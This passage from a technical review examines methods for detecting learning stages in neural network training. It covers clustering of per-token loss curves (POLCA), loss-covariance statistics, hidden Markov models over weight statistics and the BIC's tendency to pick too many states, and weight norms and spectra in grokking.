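The most direct way to group tokens is to treat each token's losses across all checkpoints as a vector and cluster the vectors. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated points unassigned. The clusters largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but they didn't separate digits that need a carried 1 from digits that don't.

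One possible reason is that predicting a token can depend on several skills. A digit in the tens place may need both the addition in its own column and a carry from the units, and its loss curve mixes the two. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which the weights moved, a method they call Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

POLCA first chooses a set of directions in weight space. Earlier research suggests that most movement during training happens in a small part of this space, where the loss is most strongly curved. At regular checkpoints, POLCA computes the direction of greatest curvature (the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), excluding directions it has already chosen. On the addition task, adding one direction every 200 steps gave 50 in total. Kangaslahti and colleagues then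 discarded the directions along which the average loss rose over training, since these probably reflect oscillation.

The next step is to calculate how much of each token's loss change came from movement along each direction. Between one checkpoint and the next, the contribution of direction $b$ to the loss change of token $x$ is

$$\text{contribution} = s_{x,b}\, d_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\, c_{x,b}\, d_b^2$$

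Here $s_{x,b}$ is the slope of the token's loss along $b$ at the first checkpoint, and $d_b$ is the distance the weights then moved along $b$. The last term corrects for curvature using $c_{x,b}$, an estimate of how strongly the token's loss curves along $b$.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −3 along one direction and 2 along another, and the weights move by 0.1 along both. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, but the ordinary loss shows only the net fall of 0.1. Adding up each direction's contributions over training gives every token a separate "projected loss" curve for each direction.

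Finally, POLCA clusters these curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups. Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues remove tokens whose projected loss rose, on average almost half of them. The remaining curves fall because of this selection, so a fall alone isn't evidence that a cluster represents a skill.

### How well POLCA found the carry

The table compares ways of splitting the loss on the addition task. The second and third columns describe the cluster with the highest share of carries. The last column gives the share of all clusters whose average break, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formula, comes after step 1,000, by which point the ordinary loss has levelled off.

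| Curves used for clustering | Share of the cluster's tokens with a carry | Share of carry tokens in the cluster | Clusters with a break after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Loss split by individual weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Loss split by random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

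The carry cluster is very unlikely to be a coincidence. With uniformly random digits, about 47% of the digits in the tens and hundreds places receive a carry, so using the ordinary loss was little better than picking those digits at random. Clusters had to contain at least 150 tokens, and a random group of that size would usually have between 39% and 55% carries. Picking the best of many clusters would raise that percentage somewhat, but not close to 97%.

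However, random directions reached 90%. This suggests that splitting the loss by direction matters more than which directions are used, and it weakens the idea that each high-curvature direction corresponds to a particular skill. The 97% is probably optimistic for data without known answers, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best on the addition task and kept the curvature directions after trying several alternatives on that task.

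The directions of high curvature have a clearer advantage in the last column, but that column is hard to interpret. On a flat, noisy curve over 10,000 steps, the break formula would usually place the break after step 1,000 by chance. The weights also tend to oscillate along directions of high curvature, so some of the late breaks may be noise. Random directions would show less of this oscillation, so their low figure doesn't rule out noise. On a falling curve, the formula marks the end of the drop, so a late break need not mean that learning began late.

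### What the clusters contained in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using 12,600 tokens and 30 directions. They discarded four directions, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A label describes the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it. It counts as simple if one or two parts of speech are enough to cover 70% of the cluster. They then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre.

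One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and a second contained similar-looking phrases, such as list items. The projected losses of these two clusters mirrored each other, as if the model were learning to tell the two constructions apart. Clusters based on the ordinary loss captured only the continuation of nouns that span several tokens and showed no breaks except very early in training.

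These results are less convincing than the carry result because there are no known correct answers to check them against. A shared label shows that the tokens are similar, but not that they went through a transition together, since similar tokens would often have similar curves even if the model learned them gradually. A useful control would apply the same labelling procedure to clusters from random directions and to groups of tokens matched for frequency. If these received simple labels almost as often, the figure of 22 out of 26 would be much weaker evidence.

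### Looking for losses that fluctuate together

Another approach looks for examples whose losses have started to rise and fall together, whether or not the losses have dropped. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) record the losses on a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training, then compute the covariance between the losses for every pair of examples. The resulting matrix is called the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after an object from quantum chemistry.

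Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures the strength of one independent pattern of fluctuation. With $n$ eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ and mean $\bar\lambda$, the two statistics are

$$\text{spectral heat capacity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (\lambda_k-\bar\lambda)^2, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If four patterns are equally strong, with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If only one pattern is present, with eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0, the heat capacity is 3 and the participation ratio is 1. A rising heat capacity may mean that many examples have begun to depend on the same change in the weights, possibly before that change is large enough to lower their losses. The leading eigenvectors identify the examples involved, which helps in finding a label.

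Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on grokking, induction heads, deep linear networks (networks whose layers only multiply and add) and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples causes much broader bad behaviour. Howe (2026) objects in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that they report no warning times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler methods. This is a serious gap, because a shared trend also produces one dominant eigenvalue. If all the losses in a window fall together, as they often do early in training, the heat capacity can rise without any new skill. Tests on runs with a known transition can't show how often such false alarms occur.

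### How many groups would appear by chance?

Examining a million loss curves instead of one also creates a million chances for a false positive. Suppose noise gives one token in a thousand a convincing drop in loss, so that a million tokens produce about 1,000 false drops. If these fall at random into 150 intervals between checkpoints, the average interval contains about seven, but the fullest typically contains about 14. An analyst who looked only at the fullest interval would see twice the usual number of tokens apparently being learned at once. Trying several directions, distance measures and minimum cluster sizes creates more chances for false positives.

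Validating a warning statistic on existing runs may not be enough to show that it works. In a study of 466 grokking runs, Howe found that a statistic computed without labels appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, even on validation data. When Howe fixed the test in advance and tried it on new runs, the statistic raised false alarms in runs where the ability never appeared. Within individual runs, it mostly detected changes Howe had deliberately made to the training procedure.

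A simple way to check whether a group of tokens is real is to follow the same tokens in a run with a different seed. Given the stability that Chang and colleagues found, a real group should mostly stay together, while one produced by noise should disperse. But tokens that share only their frequency would also stay together, so the check needs a comparison group of equally frequent tokens.

Changing the training data is a stronger test of whether the learning times are meaningful. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. The learning times therefore contain usable information, but this would be true even if learning progressed continuously, without stages.

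A cluster supports a claim about stages only once someone can say what its examples share. Knowing that the loss on 150 tokens fell together only describes one run. If the shared feature is that they all require carrying in addition, the explanation that the model learned to carry can be tested. It predicts that loss on unseen sums with a carry will fall at the same time, but loss on similar sums without one won't. Testing this is probe-based detection, using a probe suggested by the clustering. Even if the prediction holds, the stage boundary applies only to that skill, since a model can learn to carry without changing its other behavior.

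## How does a hidden Markov model divide a training run?

The clustering methods above group tokens whose losses change together. A hidden Markov model (HMM) instead groups checkpoints by assigning each one to an unseen state. An HMM trained on many runs can show that some runs went through a different sequence of states from the rest. It gives much weaker evidence that a run went through distinct stages, because the usual way of choosing the number of states picks several even when the trend is smooth.

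### From weights to states

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply an HMM to the weights, without using the loss. A network has too many weights to model directly, so they reduce each checkpoint to 14 statistics. Nine describe the distribution of the weights and biases (constants that the layers add), including the mean, the variance and the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. The other five describe how the weight matrices transform their inputs, for instance the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input.

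The next step is to standardise each statistic within each run, by subtracting its mean over time and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the statistics with the largest numbers would dominate. But standardising can make a trivial drift count as much as a large change. For example, the HMM split five BERT runs into two groups because the average weight initially rose in some and fell in others, even though it ended near 0.00004 in all five and the loss fell at about the same rate.

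The HMM assumes that a run is in one of $K$ states at each checkpoint, and that the next state depends only on the current one. In state $k$, the standardised statistics scatter around a fixed mean $\mu_k$ with covariance $\Sigma_k$. The joint probability of a sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and readings $z_1, \dots, z_T$ is

$$p(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T} N(z_t;\, \mu_{s_t}, \Sigma_{s_t})$$

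where $N$ is the Gaussian density. If switches are rare, the middle factor makes each one costly, so a single odd reading doesn't usually create a boundary. The last factor rewards states whose readings stay close to a constant level. A state in this model can't have a slope, which becomes important below.

Neither the states nor the parameters are known in advance, so the Baum-Welch algorithm alternates between estimating the two. Starting from a guess at the parameters, it uses the whole series to compute the probability that each checkpoint belongs to each state. It then re-estimates each state's mean and covariance as averages weighted by those probabilities, updates the transition probabilities, and repeats. The likelihood never falls between rounds, but the result can depend on the starting guess. The documentation of hmmlearn, a Python library for HMMs, recommends trying several starting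 points and keeping the highest-scoring model.

Baum-Welch takes the number of states as given. To choose it, Hu and colleagues train HMMs with different numbers of states on 80% of the runs and compute the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on the other 20%:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + p\ln n$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of readings. They keep the model with the lowest value. The second term penalizes extra states, much as changepoint analysis penalizes each extra cut.

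### Training maps and detour states

A "training map" shows the fitted HMM as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each switch that occurred in at least one run. Each arrow is labeled with the three statistics that most influence the new state's probability and the change in their means. The map is a line if all runs pass through the same states in the same order, and it forks if they take different routes.

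Hu and colleagues then relate these routes to convergence time, the first step at which validation accuracy passes a threshold (90% for modular addition). They use a linear regression to predict convergence time from the fraction of a run's checkpoints in each state, ignoring the order of the states. A **detour state** is one that some runs skip on the way to convergence and that has a positive regression coefficient, meaning that runs that spend a larger fraction of their checkpoints in it tend to converge later.

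The second condition is of limited use because the fractions of time spent in each state add up to 1. More time in one state means less in others, so a coefficient is meaningful mainly in comparison with the other coefficients. In one of the image-classification experiments below, all five coefficients were positive, so the detour state could be identified only by the fact that some runs skipped it.

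### Forks and lines across 40 seeds

The table shows the results for 40 random seeds per task. In sparse parities, a network must learn which three of 40 input bits determine the answer. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for. The last column comes from a comparison in which the HMM used only the L2 norm.

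| Task | Map | $R^2$ | States, all 14 statistics | States, L2 norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forked | 0.977 | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Line | 0.514 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse parities | Forked | 0.961 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Line | 0.094 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forked | 0.905 | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST | Line | 0.049 | 6 | 11 |

The $R^2$ values above 0.9 are far too high to be chance, but they aren't forecasts, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The fractions cover the whole run, including the part after convergence. If a state begins when the network generalises, the time spent before that state is the convergence time, so the regression's inputs already contain the answer. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that the states line up with generalisation in hindsight. With 40 runs and five states, an unrelated outcome would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.10,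 so the 0.094 for CIFAR-100 is about what chance would produce.

The forks in the first and third rows seem to depend on few runs. In modular addition, all runs start in state 1 and reach low loss in state 3. Some go there directly, while slower ones pass through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. In sparse parities, the slower runs pass through a detour state that the faster ones skip. According to Hu and colleagues, only a small number of runs in these grokking experiments converged faster than the rest, so the "detour" seems to be the usual route. The routes in modular addition differ mainly in how far the weight norm falls after memorisation, but drawing a general rule from this difference would be risky with so few fast runs.

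The fork in destabilised CIFAR-100 has better support. Hu and colleagues removed two features that usually make an image classifier easier to train: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The map had been a line and now forked at the first state. Of the 40 runs, 29 took a route with a mean convergence time of 3,530 steps, and 12 took one with a mean of 7,260. (One run can take both, because it can return to the first state.)

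The reverse change removed the fork from modular addition. After Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256, the network converged about 30 times faster and every seed followed the same path. They changed two things at once in both experiments, so the results don't isolate the effect of normalisation, but they do show that a training map depends on the training recipe as well as the task.

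The states don't always begin where behaviour changes. In the original modular-addition runs, the training loss falls almost to zero within state 1, so the HMM has no boundary at memorisation. The match is better in ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, where an HMM divides a modular-addition run into three states that roughly correspond to memorisation, generalisation and convergence. This is a success for a method that uses only weight statistics, but a reader would still need the loss curves to tell which boundary on the map marks generalisation.

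HMM states are hardest to interpret as training stages on CIFAR-100. The HMM has five states there, but Hu and colleagues describe the learning dynamics as smooth, and both the L1 and L2 norms rise at every switch between states.

### Five states in the PolyPythias runs

van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their fifty language-model runs, using the same kinds of statistics. They used five states for every model size, which was close to the optimum by BIC, so that they could compare sizes. (Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, also used five in an HMM fitted across data orders.) All the maps were lines except at 410 million parameters, where the two runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4, followed a different route.

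The table gives the average step at which each of the four switches occurs, leaving out those two seeds. The last column converts the steps into numbers of checkpoints, taking each step as the first checkpoint of the new state.

| Parameters | Steps of the four switches | Checkpoints in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5k, 38k, 72k, 108k | 15, 33, 34, 36, 36 |
| 31M | 7k, 42k, 69k, 104k | 17, 35, 27, 35, 40 |
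| 70M | 6k, 28k, 58k, 94k | 16, 22, 30, 36, 50 |
| 160M | 2k, 18k, 61k, 100k | 12, 16, 43, 39, 44 |
| 410M | 18k, 35k, 73k, 114k | 28, 17, 38, 41, 30 |

These dates disagree with van der Wal and colleagues' description. They write that the first switch happens around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the figures show the first between steps 2,000 and 18,000 and the next two after step 10,000 at every model size. The difference matters because they also link step 1,000 to the formation of induction heads and other circuits. The HMM doesn't support a boundary there, although the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are close enough together to have shown one.

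For the four smaller sizes, the switches happen at similar steps across seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. At 410 million parameters, the first three switches vary by more than 20,000 steps even without the outliers, so their averages are poor estimates of when any particular run switches.

### Can the states predict a bad run?

Van der Wal and colleagues also used the time spent in each state to predict final accuracy on four benchmarks. At 410 million parameters, $R^2$ was 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only ten runs, and seed 4 was so bad that it accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. Almost any measurement that separates seed 4 from the others would give a high $R^2$. With ten runs and five states, $R^2$ would average 0.44 even if the outcome were unrelated to the time spent in each state. The values for the three smallest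 sizes were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.41, which are too close to that chance level to mean much.

Van der Wal and colleagues also used HMMs fitted to smaller models, unchanged, to label the checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter runs. With labels from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models, $R^2$ was still 0.96 or 0.97, but with those from the 14-million-parameter model it was only 0.18. An analyst could therefore fit the HMM to smaller runs, which take less compute, and apply it to larger ones, at least over this range of sizes. Only the labelling was transferred. The regression still used the final accuracy of the large runs, so it did not predict the result of a run whose outcome was unknown.

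Van der Wal and colleagues also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to predict a run's final accuracy, and stopping a bad run that late saves little compute. In hindsight, the two bad seeds had behaved unusually well before their accuracy dropped: they entered state 2 early and never made the normal switch to state 3.

### A straight line can have five states

The main objection to reading HMM states as stages is that each state has a constant mean, while most weight statistics drift. Like changepoint analysis with the jump-in-level cost, an HMM can only represent drift as a series of steps, and BIC can select a model with several states even when the drift is steady.

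Suppose that a single statistic rises in a straight line over 154 checkpoints, with no noise and no stages. An HMM with one state needs a standard deviation wide enough to cover the whole rise. With five equal states, each state covers a fifth of the rise, so its standard deviation is five times smaller and the typical density of a reading is five times higher. The log-likelihood increases by

$$154 \ln 5 \approx 248 \text{ nats}$$

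The four switches cost about 18 nats, because each is an unlikely event. The five-state model has 34 free parameters (five means, five variances, 20 transition probabilities and four starting probabilities), while the one-state model has two. Halving the BIC penalty to put it on the same scale as the log-likelihood gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 32 \times \ln 154 \approx 81 \text{ nats}$$

So the five-state model scores about 150 nats better than the one-state model, which is a very large margin. The same calculation gives an advantage over one state of 129 nats for three states, 147 for four and 141 for six. Selecting by BIC would therefore give five states, even though the series has none of the structure the states are supposed to represent.

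The exact number of states is not very meaningful, since it depends on details unrelated to learning. Adding noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the total rise lowers the best number to three. More data makes the problem worse. Using ten identical runs instead of one raises the best number to about twelve, because the gain in likelihood grows tenfold while the penalty per parameter grows by less than half.

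Adding statistics can reduce the number of states. If each state has its own unrestricted covariance matrix, 14 statistics require 119 parameters per state for the means and covariances. But when all 14 drift along one line, splitting the run narrows the spread in only one direction, so the gain in fit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This would explain why Hu and colleagues' HMMs had 3 to 6 states with all the statistics but 5 to 15 with the L2 norm alone. They regard the smaller number as an advantage because each state is easier to interpret, but it may only reflect the larger penalty for extra parameters.

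In other fields, BIC has often chosen too many hidden states when the model was misspecified. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) simulated data from two states and then fitted models that were slightly wrong in one of seven ways. In six of the seven cases, BIC chose too many states in at least 70% of the simulations, and in two of them it did so every time. With the correct model, it always chose two. *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (2020) reports that, with animal-movement data, BIC tends to support more states than are biologically reasonable because extra states make up for structure that the model lacks. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. According to *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012), a misspecified model should converge on the closest available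 approximation, which may not have the scientifically correct number of states.

### Does this explain the PolyPythias switches?

At 14 million parameters, the states closely match what a steady drift would produce. After a first state of 15 checkpoints, the rest are divided almost equally, into states of 33, 34, 36 and 36. Steady drift can also explain why the first state is shorter. Eleven of its checkpoints come from before step 1,000, when the weights have had little time to move, so a steadily drifting statistic would have a cluster of nearly equal values there.

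State lengths are less regular at the other model sizes. At 160 million parameters, the second state has 16 checkpoints and the last has 44. This rules out a perfectly straight line, but the training statistics could still follow a smooth curve. A statistic that changes quickly at first and then slows down would produce short early states and long later ones, and weights often change this way when the learning rate decays. Runs that share a smooth drift would also switch states at similar steps, so agreement between seeds isn't good evidence for a real event here, though it normally would be.

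However, the drift can produce states only if it remains after standardisation, and it's unclear whether it does. Hu and colleagues standardise over time within each run, which leaves a drift intact. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardise the statistics across seeds "for each checkpoint within each model size". Taken literally, this would remove any trend that all seeds share. For example, if the weight norm rose from 100 to 200 in every run, standardisation would set the average over the ten seeds to 0 at every checkpoint, leaving only each run's position relative to the others.

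On that reading, neither the straight-line objection nor the usual interpretation of the states applies. If all ten runs are in the same state at a checkpoint, standardisation gives each statistic mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the runs, whatever that state is. A synchronised switch could then come only from a change in how the statistics correlate. Such a change seems unlikely to produce four switches at similar steps in every run, so perhaps the standardisation pooled all checkpoints and seeds of a given size, which would preserve the drift.

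The 410-million-parameter runs don't settle the matter. If two of ten runs moved away together from the other eight, standardising across seeds at each checkpoint would put the two at +2 and the eight at −0.5, even if the eight hadn't changed. The switch from state 2 to state 3, which only the normal runs make, involves falls of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.50 in its three main statistics. These falls match what this artefact would produce, in which case the boundary in the normal runs would mark when the bad runs changed. But a steady drift standardised over time would move by about 0.7 between neighbouring states, so drift could also produce falls of this size. Refitting the HMM with each standardisation in turn would resolve this with little compute.

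### Comparing the HMM with equal blocks

A simple way to test whether HMM boundaries carry information is to replace them with evenly spaced ones. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) applied this test to separate classifiers trained on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, rather than to checkpoints from one run. Guan fitted an HMM to the classifiers' weights in chronological order. Using BIC, Guan selected 11 states for the 35 Reddit periods and 16 for the 56 Yelp periods, an average of only three to four periods per state.

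The classifiers worked better on data from periods in the same state. On Reddit posts, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.1092 higher for same-state periods than for others. But dividing the timeline into the same number of equal blocks gave a difference of 0.1041, or 95% of that advantage. For Yelp, the differences were 0.0184 with the HMM and 0.0167 with equal blocks, or 91%. The remaining advantage was statistically significant, so the HMM's boundaries weren't arbitrary, but most of the benefit came simply from grouping neighbouring periods. Guan attributes this to a few large shifts in each timeline, which any division into consecutive blocks would tend to catch. Gradual drift would also explain it, since neighbouring periods would then resemble each other wherever the boundaries fell.

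The same comparison would be easy to run on PolyPythias with a measurement the HMM hadn't used, such as the similarity of the models' answers at different checkpoints. If checkpoints in the same HMM state were no more alike than equally distant checkpoints on either side of a boundary, there would be little reason to call the states stages. Another option is the autoregressive HMM that Hu and colleagues suggest, in which each reading also depends on earlier ones. A single state can then follow a steady drift, and an extra state improves the fit enough to offset its penalty only if it captures a change in how the statistics move.

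## Do weight norms and weight spectra mark a transition?

The hidden Markov models above combined many weight statistics, but some researchers have looked for transitions in a single statistic. The two main candidates are the weight norm (the L2 norm of all the weights) and the heavy-tail exponent α, which describes how unevenly a layer stretches its inputs. Both change in runs that grok. However, the norm at which a network generalises depends on the training settings, and some networks generalise while their norm is rising. The evidence for α mostly comes from comparing phases that researchers had already defined by accuracy.

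### Why a shrinking norm seemed to trigger grokking

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. While a network is memorising, the updates from the loss usually outweigh this shrinkage, because larger weights make its outputs more confident and so lower the training loss. Once the training loss is close to zero, those updates almost vanish and the norm falls from its starting value $w_0$ roughly as

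$$w(t) = w_0\, e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that this slow fall explains the delay in grokking. They trained networks with the norm held at various values and plotted the resulting losses. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above some value $w_c$. The test loss was lowest near $w_c$ and higher on both sides. A network that starts well above $w_c$ can therefore memorise its training data without shrinking. It then drifts down to $w_c$, where it generalises, after a time of about

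$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, the norm would halve in about 700 steps at a decay strength of 1, and in about 7,000 steps at a strength of 0.1.

When a small network learned to imitate another network, the time it took to fit the training data didn't depend on weight decay, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues also induced grokking on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 images, and they nearly eliminated it on an arithmetic task by keeping the weight norm small.

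In later experiments, stronger weight decay also usually brought grokking forward, but the time to generalise wasn't exactly inversely proportional to the decay strength $\lambda$. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted 297 runs and found that this time scaled as $\lambda^{-0.64}$. In Verma (2026), *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, raising the decay strength 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0, cut the time 13-fold, from 1,090 epochs to 83.

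### How low is the norm when a network generalises?

Kataria tracked the weight norm in 20 runs of small networks on modular addition and division. In all 14 runs that had a clear delay between memorising and generalising, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. Kataria conjectures that networks generalise when this ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

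The agreement between the 14 runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run used weight decay and the norm fell steadily after memorisation, so it would have been lower at any later step. The ratio could date the transition only if it were nearly the same in every run, but it ranged from 0.31 to 0.54 across the middle half of the runs, and the other half fell outside that range. If the norm shrinks exponentially, it takes 1.9 times as long to reach a ratio of 0.31 as to reach 0.54. Kataria also dated both events by accuracy (99% on the training data and 95% on the test data), not by the norm.

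Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found a much steadier weight norm by changing one setting at a time. They trained small networks on modular addition and recorded the norm when test accuracy first reached 90%.

| What they varied | Settings | Norm at generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the addition table used for training | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 | 56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1, 55.7 |
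| Learning rate | Three values over a tenfold range | 48.9, 48.7, 49.1 |
| Weight decay | 3, 1, 0.3 | 49, 55, 63 |
| Modulus (size of the task) | 29, 41, 59, 79, 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61, 67 |

In the first two rows the norm varies by only 1–2%, even though the learning rate changed the time to generalise sevenfold. The norm fell by about 1.5% while test accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, so with fixed settings an analyst could date grokking from the norm almost as precisely as from the accuracy curve. But the analyst would first have to find the critical norm from similar runs, using test accuracy.

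The last two rows show why the value doesn't carry over to new settings. Suppose an analyst measured a critical norm of 55 with a weight decay of 1 and used it to detect generalisation in other runs. With a weight decay of 3, the norm would pass 55 before the network generalised at 49, so detection would come too early. With a weight decay of 0.3, the network would generalise at 63, so detection would come late, or never if the norm settled above 55. A universal detector would need a formula for the critical norm that covered every task, architecture and training recipe, and no such formula is known.

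In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) looked for a common threshold across architectures. To compare networks of different sizes, they used the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In five networks of width 512, including transformers and simpler feed-forward networks, the root-mean-square weight at generalisation averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 (14.5% of the mean). They conclude that the threshold depends on a network's width, not on its architecture or optimiser.

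Their own figures don't support this very well. Raising the transformer's weight decay from 1 to 5 lowered its value from 0.0254 to 0.0160, with no change in width. The one network of width 256 had a value of 0.0695, but it also differed in depth and training settings, so width may not be the reason. Each configuration was run only once. In every run, the norm fell quickly towards a low plateau, and the network generalised when the norm was near that plateau. Networks that generalise after their norms have nearly levelled off will have similar norms whether or not the norm causes anything.

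The norm curve's one clear feature is its peak, which comes too early to mark the jump in test accuracy. In a run by Truong and colleagues, the norm peaked near step 340, during memorisation, and the network generalised later, as the norm fell. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the weights also began to shrink long before the test loss dropped. A changepoint method applied to the norm would be more likely to find the end of memorisation than the jump in test accuracy.

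### Grokking at a fixed or rising norm

Truong and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to reach its critical norm to generalise. After memorisation, they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. The networks generalised at every norm in the main experiment, but those with larger norms took much longer. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median time was 1,492 steps at 85% of the critical norm, 4,077 at 100%, 13,426 at 115% and 27,925 at 130%. Up to about 125%, the time grew exponentially with the norm. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely changed the time by no more than about 15%.

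This is good evidence that the norm affects how soon these networks generalise. It is also the clearest evidence against using the norm to detect the transition, because the networks generalised while their norm was constant.

The effect also depends on the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, so the size of the weights before it has little effect on the output. When Truong and colleagues changed the amount of training data for a transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied by 15–17%. Only the norm of the final matrix, which turns the internal signals into output scores, stayed within 3–5%. Since most modern language models use some form of normalisation, their total norm is probably the wrong quantity to track. Truong and colleagues also tested sparse parities in a network without normalisation, and the critical norm again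 changed with the amount of data.

Some networks generalise while their weight norm is rising. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second network learning addition modulo 107. With only 20% of the addition table, the second network did not generalise within 30,000 iterations on its own, but it generalised quickly when it was also trained to match the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. It did so even without weight decay, and its norm kept increasing.

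So the norm doesn't have to fall, but distillation is unusual because the teacher's outputs contain extra information about the solution. Without a teacher, Singh and colleagues' networks needed weight decay to generalise within 15,000 iterations, even with 30% of the table. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes two counterexamples without a teacher. Kumar and colleagues saw the norm rise while a network grokked modular addition without weight decay, and Golechha saw the same on MNIST with a modified loss. A control experiment with matched norms in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also suggests that the signal just before generalisation is a change in the network's representations rather than its norm.

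### What the spectrum of a layer measures

The norm compresses a whole network into one number and ignores how the weights are arranged. The spectrum of a weight matrix retains some of that information. A matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual analysis works with their squares, divided by the length of the matrix's longer side. These are the eigenvalues $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of the layer's correlation matrix. (An analyst can also compute the spectrum of the weight updates, but α describes the weights themselves.)

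Random matrix theory provides a baseline. If the entries of a large matrix are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all of its eigenvalues fall within a range that depends only on $\sigma$ and the matrix's shape. For a 784-by-200 matrix, the range is about $0.25\sigma^2$ to $2.27\sigma^2$. Training typically pushes some eigenvalues far above the upper limit, and the density of these large eigenvalues $x$ often falls roughly as a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, with the layer's stretching more concentrated in a few directions.

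The open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates α for each layer without needing any training or test data. If $n$ eigenvalues lie above the start of the tail, $x_{\min}$, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

WeightWatcher tries different starting points for the tail and keeps the one for which the fitted and actual distributions are closest. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) reports that the estimate of α is very sensitive to the starting point, and that starting the tail too far out makes α too large.

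Small layers also provide little data for estimating α. The MNIST network in their study has weight matrices of 200 by 784, 200 by 200 and 10 by 200, which have at most 200, 200 and 10 non-zero singular values, and the tail contains only some of these. The standard error of the estimate is about $(\hat\alpha - 1)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the tail. With 50 values, this is 0.14 when α is 2 and 1.1 when α is 8.88. These errors are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that the values are independent and that the start of the tail is known, and neither is true here. They are small enough to distinguish an α of 9 from one of 3, but it would be hard to find the exact step at which α passes 2.

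### What happens to α when a network groks?

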